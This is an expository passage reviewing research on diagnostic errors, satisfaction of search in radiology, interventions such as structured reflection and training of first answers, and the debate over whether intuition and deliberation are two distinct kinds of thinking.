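Doctors can be misled by what comes to mind first. In several experiments, doctors who had studied one case tended to repeat its diagnosis when they later saw a case that looked similar but had a different cause. The researchers chose cases that would mislead people, so these experiments don't show how often recent experience biases diagnosis in practice. In two other studies, a recent example of the same disease helped doctors recognise it.

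*Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) disputes Norman's conclusion and points out that doctors seldom record the steps in their reasoning, which makes faults in those steps hard to detect. The lack of records also makes such faults hard to rule out. The dispute is also partly about words, since a doctor may know a disease well and still not think of it when a patient has an unusual form.

### Missing the second abnormality

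The problem is clearer in radiology, where doctors may stop searching after finding a real abnormality. Radiologists are more likely to miss an abnormality if they have already found another on the same scan, an effect known as satisfaction of search. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) describes a 48-year-old woman whose mammogram showed an obvious tumour in her right breast. A later scan revealed a second cancer in the left breast, and doctors then found a sign of it on the original mammogram.

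Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, report that such misses may account for up to a third of some kinds of radiological error. Early evidence went against the explanation implied by the name "satisfaction of search", that radiologists stop looking once they are satisfied. In one experiment, when researchers added an artificial nodule to chest X-rays that already contained an abnormality, radiologists missed the original abnormality more often but spent just as long on the image.

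However, readers can spend the same total time on a scan but less of it searching, because examining and reporting the first finding takes time. A later study of chest CT scans, which show the body in slices, measured the time readers spent on each part. When a nodule had been added, they spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained it and 12 seconds less on the rest.

In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a simpler task to separate searching from reporting. People looked for transparent faces hidden in pictures of forests and clicked on any they found. Each picture had up to two faces, and people had an average of about 30 seconds per picture. The researchers showed the same faint face in the same place, either alone or with a more obvious face elsewhere in the picture.

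| Participants | Found the faint face when it was alone | Found it when there was also an obvious face |
|---|---|---|
| 60 members of the public | 58% | 48% |
| 18 radiologists | 69% | 50% |

Members of the public who missed the faint face had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds when it was the only face, but 12.8 seconds when they had found the obvious one. People who searched longer after finding an obvious face found more of the faint ones (a correlation of 0.54). This is good evidence that stopping early contributes to misses, though the researchers didn't make anyone search longer to see whether that would help. The radiologists also seemed to stop early, but the sample was small, and a programming error prevented the researchers from separating the time radiologists spent searching from the time they spent reporting.

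Stopping early can't fully explain why radiologists miss abnormalities. In a study of chest X-rays by Samuel and colleagues, radiologists had looked at about 90 per cent of the abnormalities they missed. Adamo and colleagues describe two other explanations. Finding one abnormality may prepare people to look for similar ones, much as a familiar checkmate draws a chess player's eyes to the wrong squares. Keeping the first finding in mind may also take up working memory. In laboratory searches, people missed fewer second targets when the first one disappeared once found.

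The size of the effect also depends on how researchers calculate it. Many counted only the images in which people found the obvious target first. That leaves out images in which the faint target was easy enough to find first, so people seem worse at finding faint targets than they are. *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* cites a radiology study that found no significant effect when it included every case. Hollingworth and colleagues still found the effect when they repeated their analysis with a correction for this selection.

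### Asking doctors to think more

A remedy can prompt doctors to think more, give them knowledge they lack, or change which answer comes to mind first. Trials of these remedies also provide evidence about what causes the errors, which is disputed. If a prompt that adds no information corrects an error, the doctor must already have had the knowledge to avoid it.

Simply asking people to think more has done little to improve accuracy. In three experiments, doctors told to be careful and thorough were no more accurate than doctors told to work as fast as they could. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a prompt with the mnemonic "SLOW" in a randomised trial that used written cases designed to induce bias. According to *Diagnostic Reboot*, the prompt made no difference to accuracy.

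Extreme time pressure can cause errors. In one experiment, beginners made more mistakes when they were repeatedly warned that they were falling behind, although the warnings may have made them anxious as well as hurried. A specific warning can be more useful than a general one. Sílvia Mamede and colleagues found that doctors became more accurate when told that faculty members had found the cases difficult.

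Teaching doctors about biases has been disappointing too. They learn to define the biases, but the few trials that measured diagnosis found no improvement. Another experiment compared two checklists. With one, doctors checked whether they had considered the flaws of heuristic thinking. It didn't help, and they still had to come up with possible diagnoses themselves. The other listed 25 diagnoses that might explain the patient's symptoms, and it made doctors more accurate.

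### Reflecting on the alternatives

Mamede, Henk Schmidt and colleagues developed a more structured form of reflection. A doctor returns to the case, writes down its features and marks any that don't fit the current diagnosis. The doctor then lists other possible diagnoses and checks what supports or contradicts each. This makes it harder to look only for reasons to keep the first diagnosis.

In one of their experiments, published in 2010, earlier cases misled residents (doctors training in a specialty) when new cases resembled them. The residents became more accurate when they went back and reflected on the new cases in this way, though some of the improvement may have come from seeing the cases again. *From Classroom to Clinic*, a 2025 review, describes another study, of 79 residents who received suggested diagnoses with their cases. Reflection reduced the share of misleading suggestions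 they accepted from 25.9 to 17.6 per cent and, when the suggestion was correct, raised their accuracy from 49.1 to 62.0 per cent.

Reflection helps most when a case is difficult but within the doctor's knowledge. In one comparison, reflection improved residents' diagnoses of complex cases but not simple ones, which they could already solve. It helped medical students only with the simple cases, presumably because they knew too little about the complex ones.

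Reviews of the research are cautiously favourable. Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016), in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, found consistent benefits from guided reflection and from "cognitive forcing", which makes doctors stop and consider alternatives. The later "SLOW" trial counts against the finding on cognitive forcing. Prakash and colleagues (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, reviewed 44 studies of 4,380 medical professionals. According to Monash Health's *Cognitive Bias Scoping Review* (2020), they found that only reflection was successful, and only five of the 44 studies had results rated as clear and likely to be true. Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, combined 26 studies and found that these tools improved diagnostic accuracy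 slightly.

Most of these trials used written cases, and the experimenters told people when to reflect. At work, doctors have to notice for themselves that a diagnosis needs another look. Monteiro and colleagues tested this in 2015 by letting residents choose which of their quick diagnoses to review. The residents tended to choose the cases they had got wrong, so they had some sense of their mistakes. But they changed only 8 per cent of their wrong diagnoses, and their overall accuracy barely improved.

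### Adding a second reader

A second person can catch an error that the first has no reason to suspect. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance* tested this with four radiologists who read lung scans alone and then with the help of a trained radiographer, a specialist in taking medical images. On average, the radiologists found 77.5 per cent of the abnormalities alone and 90.8 per cent with the radiographer's help.

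The average number of false alarms also rose, from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan. Detection improved by 22 percentage points for the radiologist who had found the fewest abnormalities when working alone, but by only one point for the radiologist who had found the most. The study didn't test whether the second reader corrected early stopping in particular, and a radiologist can also miss an abnormality after a long search.

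For people who work alone, *Why we still miss breast cancers* sensibly recommends examining the whole image before concentrating on the main finding. Technical aids meant to direct attention have had mixed results. Adamo and colleagues report that having a computer mark suspicious areas mostly failed to reduce second misses, and that injecting a dye to make abnormalities clearer increased such misses, perhaps because the bright areas drew attention away from the rest of the image.

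### Training a better first answer

If people could learn to think of the right answer first, they wouldn't need to notice and correct a mistake. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) tried to teach this with the bat-and-ball problem in *From bias to sound intuiting*. They told people the answer and explained why 10 cents is wrong, but didn't teach algebra or mention the shortcut of halving the tempting answer.

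In their second experiment, people saw three such explanations and then solved similar problems with different objects and numbers. The researchers used the two-response method, with an eight-second limit on the first answer. Two months later, 34 of the 47 trained people returned for another test and a second round of training. The table shows how often these people were right.

| Time of test | First answer | Final answer |
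|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.4% | 12.3% |
| Just after training | 57.8% | 66.4% |
| Two months later | 40.0% | 51.5% |
| After a second training | 69.5% | 75.0% |

Most of the improvement appeared in people's first answers, so they weren't just getting better at correcting themselves. A control group that practised without explanations improved by only about six percentage points. The people who returned had started with scores similar to the whole trained group's, so the lasting benefit probably doesn't come from better reasoners being more likely to return.

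Boissin and colleagues argue that a few minutes is too short to learn algebra from nothing, so people already knew the arithmetic but didn't see how to apply it. This helps explain why an explanation can work when a warning doesn't, since someone told only that 10 cents is wrong still has to work out what to do instead.

But the benefit was narrow. Training on the bat and ball problem didn't improve people's answers to problems like the one about widgets, or to ordinary arithmetic problems, any more than practice alone did. It did help with a closer variation, in which a bat and two balls cost $2.60 and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls. One ball costs 15 cents, so someone who had only learned to halve the tempting answer of 60 cents would wrongly answer 30 cents.

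After training, correct first answers to this problem rose from about 6 per cent to about 28 per cent, and correct final answers rose from about 15 per cent to about 42 per cent. Some people must therefore have understood more than a halving rule. But people who still got the ordinary problems wrong gave the halved answer more often than before, so the explanation may have led them to swap one misleading shortcut for another.

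### Feedback on planning

People can also learn which possibilities to examine. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (2022), Frederick Callaway, Falk Lieder and colleagues used a route-planning task in which people click to reveal hidden rewards. Early rewards were little help in predicting later ones, so it was best to start with the distant locations, which had the largest gains and losses. A computer tutor calculated the best way to plan and gave people feedback on their clicks, including a delay when they chose badly.

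People who practised with the tutor planned better than those who practised without its feedback. The benefit lasted and carried over to a harder version of the task. The training transferred more widely than in Boissin and colleagues' work, but the harder version had a similar structure, so the same planning strategy still worked.

The tutor's feedback depended on these clicks. Doctors consider most alternatives in their heads, so to be trained this way they would first have to write the alternatives down, as they do in structured reflection.

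## Are there really two kinds of thinking?

In a training study by Boissin and colleagues, many people solved bat-and-ball problems in their first response after a few minutes of explanation, although other people have to work the answer out. If the same answer can come from intuition or deliberation, the two may be less different than their names suggest. De Neys (2021) notes in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking* that psychologists have argued for at least 30 years about whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree.

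The argument is confusing partly because people who believe in two kinds of thinking can mean different things. The strongest claim is that the brain has two separate systems. A weaker claim is that there are two kinds of process, which may share much of the same machinery, as walking and running both use the legs but only a runner leaves the ground between steps. The rival view is that intuition and deliberation are two ends of one scale, like a brisk walk and a slow one.

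Few theorists in this debate now claim that the mind has exactly two systems, one for intuition and one for deliberation. Evans and Stanovich hold that intuition comes from many systems, and Evans doubts that even deliberation has a dedicated system. In a 2012 chapter, he compared it to a committee that forms to deal with one problem and then disbands. Kaj Sotala (2019) quotes this passage in *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

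Evans and Stanovich defend the weaker claim that there are two kinds of process. They accept that people deliberate with varying degrees of care, but argue that this doesn't make intuition a less careful form of deliberation.

### Do the features go together?

In 2009, Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul questioned whether the features usually listed for each system occur together as reliably as a two-system theory seems to require. David Melnikoff and John Bargh developed this objection in 2018. According to Sotala, they considered whether a process is efficient, intentional, controllable and conscious. Psychologists have described intuition as efficient but unintentional, uncontrollable and unconscious, and deliberation as the reverse. Melnikoff and Bargh pointed out that nobody had measured how closely these features go together, and gave examples of processes that combine features of both.

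A skilled typist doesn't consciously monitor each keystroke, but starts typing only on purpose. People can learn a task without being able to state the rule behind it, and this unconscious learning can be slower than learning the rule in words. In the bat-and-ball problem, people can't easily stop 10 cents from coming to mind, but this happens only if they are trying to solve the problem.

Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer objected in 2011 that six two-way distinctions, such as conscious or unconscious, allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Only two of these would occur if the features always went together.

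Evans and Stanovich reply that no theorist they know of predicts this, and that hardly any theory in psychology could meet such a standard. They say the critics are attacking a set of typical features, when the theory needs only the defining ones. In their account, intuition is defined by autonomy, and deliberation by the use of working memory to think hypothetically. On this view, fast deliberation and partly conscious intuition don't contradict the theory, just as flightless birds don't contradict the definition of a bird.

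This answers most of the examples, but the 10-cent example is harder to dismiss because it concerns autonomy, a defining feature. If an autonomous process runs whenever its trigger appears, reading the problem should be enough to produce the answer, whether or not the person means to solve it. Evans and Stanovich could say that the person's goal is part of the trigger. That seems reasonable, but it makes autonomy harder to test, since a theorist could add a goal to the trigger whenever a process failed to run.

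### Two rules or two processes?

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also argued that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules, so there is no need for two kinds of process. One of their examples was belief bias. In three experiments by Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), people judged whether the conclusions of syllogisms followed from the premises. The table shows how often they said yes.

| Conclusion | It follows | It doesn't follow |
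|---|---|---|
| Believable | 89% | 71% |
| Unbelievable | 56% | 10% |

Both logic and belief affected the answers. A dual-process theorist might attribute the effect of logic to deliberation and the effect of belief to intuition. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer thought people might simply have two rules that sometimes conflict, such as "accept what follows" and "accept what is plausible".

Evans and Stanovich agree that this kind of conflict shows only that two things influence the answer. But they point out that any process a computer can imitate follows rules in some sense, so two processes can both follow rules and still work differently.

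Evans and Stanovich's better evidence is that people rely more on belief and less on logic when time pressure or a memory load gives them less opportunity to deliberate. If these conditions only made the task harder, people should guess more, and both belief and logic should have less effect on their answers. Evans and Stanovich also cite brain-imaging studies in which different areas were active when people answered by logic and when they answered by belief. This is weaker evidence for exactly two kinds of process, because Evans notes that different reasoning tasks use many different areas, so counting kinds by brain area could give dozens.

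### What does the definition predict?

A theory that keeps only its defining features is harder to refute, but it may also predict less. Evans and Stanovich still predict from theirs that people with greater cognitive ability should do better on problems that require deliberation, but have little advantage when they can answer from experience. Results on Wason's card puzzle fit this prediction, since ability matters much less when the rule is about something familiar.

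But to make such predictions, a theorist has to know in advance which problems require deliberation, and the two-response experiments show how hard this is. People in those experiments solved conflict problems either by intuition or by very quick deliberation. The definition is consistent with both explanations, but it would not have helped anyone predict the result.

The definition also leaves the boundary unclear, because people can use a little working memory or a lot. Someone adding 2 and 2 uses almost none, someone adding 38 and 47 uses some, and someone multiplying 17 by 24 uses more. Unless something changes abruptly along the way, fast and slow thinking look like two ends of one scale.

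### One rising curve

When time pressure weakens the effect of logic on people's answers and strengthens the effect of belief, researchers usually infer that two different processes are involved. This inference assumes that whatever underlies the answers affects them in the same way with and without a time limit. If it doesn't, a single underlying quantity could produce the same result.

State-trace analysis is a way to check for this. Suppose people judge every argument by a single quantity, how strong it seems, and are never less likely to accept an argument that seems stronger. The table gives invented acceptance rates for four kinds of argument, from weakest to strongest.

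| Argument | Accepted without a time limit | Accepted with a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid, unbelievable | 20% | 25% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 50% | 35% |
| Invalid, believable | 60% | 75% |
| Valid, believable | 90% | 85% |

With the time limit, the average effect of validity falls from 30 percentage points to 10, while the effect of believability rises from 40 to 50. One quantity is enough to explain these results, though a psychologist could easily take them as evidence for two processes. If we plot a point for each of the four kinds of argument, with the acceptance rate without a time limit on the horizontal axis and the rate with one on the vertical axis, each point is higher and further to the right than the last, so a single rising curve passes through all four.

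Suppose people accepted valid, unbelievable arguments more often than invalid, believable ones without a time limit, but less often with one. If acceptance rates with a time limit were plotted against rates without one, the line between the points for the two kinds of argument would slope downwards. A single measure of strength would not be enough to explain this, because it could rank the arguments in only one order.

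In *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (2019), Stephens, Matzke and Hayes applied this method to experiments that Evans and Stanovich had cited as evidence for two kinds of process. One was the study by Evans and Curtis-Holmes in which a deadline increased belief bias. Its four data points fell very close to a single rising curve.

Stephens and colleagues ran 16 tests on data from nine papers. Most of the papers didn't report how much people's scores varied, so the researchers had to assume a standard deviation. Six of the tests ruled out a single curve when they assumed 10 percentage points, but none did at 20 or 30. Comparable experiments had found about 15 to 25 points, so assuming 10 probably overstates the evidence for two quantities. Three of the six tests compared beginners with experts in logic, two concerned the card puzzle under time pressure, and one compared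 people with more and less working memory.

These results weaken the case for two processes but don't show that there is only one. Some experiments had too few conditions to reveal a change of order, and the study by Evans and Curtis-Holmes had just four. Two processes could also affect both measures together, or each contribute to an overall impression of strength. Conversely, a second quantity might be how cautious people are about saying yes, rather than a second kind of thinking.

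*Are there two processes in reasoning?* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2018) compares deductive judgements, about whether a conclusion must be true, with inductive judgements, about whether it is plausible. Many dual-process theorists expect deliberation to contribute more to deductive judgements and intuition more to inductive ones. The researchers used an extension of state-trace analysis to test a large set of models on three sets of data, and only one of the testable models could account for all three sets. In that model, people judge an argument's strength in the same way for both questions but set a separate threshold for each.

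For example, if strength runs from 0 to 1, a person might call an argument plausible above 0.5 but call its conclusion certain only above 0.9. They would then call an argument with a strength of 0.7 plausible but not call its conclusion certain, even though they had assessed it only once. *The dimensionality of reasoning* (Hayes, Stephens and colleagues, 2018) also concludes from three experiments that a single process can explain both kinds of judgement.

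This is a serious problem for the idea that induction is intuitive and deduction is deliberate. It is less so for the distinction between intuition and deliberation, because people can think carefully about what is plausible and answer quickly about what must be true.

### Better choices by the same process

Researchers can also look for two processes by comparing people who tend to reflect with people who don't. Glöckner and Jekel (2026) did this in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, with 249 people and a task without lures. In each of 250 rounds, people chose between two stocks after seeing what four experts predicted and how often each expert had been right.

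Suppose one expert who is right 80 per cent of the time favours stock A, and two who are each right 70 per cent of the time favour stock B. The first expert's prediction gives odds of 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, in favour of A. If the experts' errors are independent, we can multiply the other two experts' odds of 70 to 30, which gives about 5.4 to 1 in favour of B, so B is the better choice. Someone using take-the-best would follow the most reliable expert and choose A.

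People with higher scores on a seven-question version of the Cognitive Reflection Test made the better choice more often (a correlation of 0.32). Intelligence explained more than half of this advantage, and the rest was not statistically significant. Higher scorers took no longer to choose and were no more confident in their choices. Lower scorers were no more likely to rely on take-the-best or to weight the experts equally.

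The same model best described people's choices, whatever their score. In this model, a person forms a mental network that links each expert's predictions to the two stocks. The parts that fit together strengthen each other until the person favours one stock. When the evidence is evenly balanced, this takes longer and leaves the person less sure. The model matched 84 per cent of choices by people with the lowest score and 91 per cent by those with the highest. Glöckner and Jekel conclude that reflective people apparently use the same process as others, but more consistently.

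Part of this improvement in fit is unsurprising. The model usually favours the same option as probability theory, so anyone who chooses better will tend to match it more closely. The timing of people's choices and their confidence are more informative, because people could choose well without following the model's pattern. The model's predictions correlated with both timing and confidence at roughly 0.4 to 0.6 for everyone except the seven people who scored zero.

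A dual-process theorist could still say that everyone solved this task by intuition, since all the information was on the screen and none of it was misleading. If so, the study compares better and worse intuition. Glöckner and Jekel partly answer this by citing a recent experiment in which researchers told people either to go with their intuition or to deliberate. Deliberation improved people's choices, and the model described deliberate choices even better than intuitive ones. But Glöckner and Jekel acknowledge that their own comparison of processes was exploratory and that people may reason differently in other tasks.

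### A chain of intuitions

Intuition and deliberation could consist of the same basic steps, combined differently. Sotala argues that deliberation is largely a chain of intuitive steps, with working memory carrying the result of one step to the next.

One of Sotala's examples is 17 × 24. Few people know the answer at once, but many know that 10 × 24 is 240. They can hold that number in mind while they work out 7 × 20 = 140 and 7 × 4 = 28, add these to get 168, and then add 240 to get 408. Each step comes fairly easily, and the effort is in remembering the results so far and the steps that remain.

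Sotala goes through ten examples of deliberation from Kahneman's book in the same way. To count how often the letter *a* appears on a page, for instance, a person recognises each *a* without effort and adds one to a total held in working memory. Van Opheusden and colleagues' model of four-in-a-row has a similar structure, because it scores each position quickly and then combines many of these scores in a search.

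This would explain why deliberation can go wrong even when people take their time. A false intuition at the start can carry through every later step, and someone who has learned a bad rule can follow it carefully to a wrong answer. It also suggests how practice could turn deliberation into intuition, as several steps become a single familiar one.

On Sotala's account, both sides of the debate could be partly right. Chains of intuitive steps can be any length, so deliberation is a matter of degree. But holding one result while working on another takes more than a single step, which fits Evans and Stanovich's definition.

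The proposal is an interpretation of earlier research, and Sotala relies partly on introspection to break the examples into steps. The proposal also has to explain how people select the next step. Sotala suggests that they have learned rules for this, some of which may be used only in deliberation. If those rules work differently from ordinary intuitions, there may still be two kinds of process.

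### Habits and plans

The distinction between relying on learned values (model-free choice) and looking ahead (model-based choice) may seem to be the same as the one between fast and slow thinking. Evans and Stanovich similarly contrast choices based on experience with choices based on simulating the consequences, and they associate the second with deliberation.

The two distinctions overlap when someone plans an unfamiliar journey or takes the usual route home without thinking. But one is about the information used to make a choice and the other is about how much working memory the choice requires, so they need not match.

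| | Little working memory | Much working memory |
|---|---|---|
| Learned values | Taking the usual route home | Carefully weighing up which of several restaurants has usually been best |
| Looking ahead | Seeing that a stack of plates is about to fall | Planning several moves in chess |

People's quick judgements of block towers suggest that looking ahead is not always deliberate. Each distinction also covers things the other leaves out. Recognising a face is intuitive, but it doesn't depend on which actions have earned rewards. Checking a syllogism requires deliberation, but there may be no action to plan. So evidence that people mix model-free and model-based choice, such as Daw and colleagues' results from the two-step task, doesn't show that there are two kinds of thinking in general.

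### Does it matter who is right?

Some critics would drop dual-process theory. They argue that the switch problem (how people know when to deliberate) arises only because theorists have divided the mind in two. Researchers could instead ask how much time and effort a problem takes, and how people learn from experience when to put in extra effort.

But an explanation of how people decide to make more effort still answers De Neys's question. De Neys describes his argument about switching as "completely orthogonal" to the debate over one or two processes. Whether deliberation is a different process or more of the same one, something must lead a person to think harder about one problem than another. His model of competing intuitions doesn't depend on which view is right either, since the gap between two intuitions could start a new process or increase effort.

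In the 2021 paper, De Neys goes further and argues that there is no good evidence to settle which view is right, and that settling it would make no difference to psychologists. Even if they knew that intuition and deliberation differ in kind, they would still have to find out when people deliberate and what happens when they do.

The philosopher Aliya Dewey replies, in *Commentary on De Neys (2021)*, that sciences need to sort things into types to generalise about them. Dewey agrees that opposite ends of a scale don't make two kinds, and that drawing a line somewhere along it would be arbitrary. Dewey argues that the better question is whether people use two types of procedure to reach their answers.

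Dewey suggests looking at what happens when people notice a conflict and start to think harder. Their effort might increase suddenly or gradually. A sudden increase would give psychologists a natural place to divide the two kinds of thinking, but Dewey says dual-process theorists would also have to show that people use importantly different procedures before and after it.

In *Analytic Engagement and the Perils of Reframing the Dual- and Single-Process Models Debate*, De Neys was not persuaded and warned of the difficulties. Dewey also concedes that nobody yet knows how to run the test, and suspects it will require measuring the brain as well as behaviour. Averages across people could be misleading. If each person switched suddenly but at a different level of doubt, the group's average effort would still rise smoothly, so researchers would need to follow the same person through many problems.
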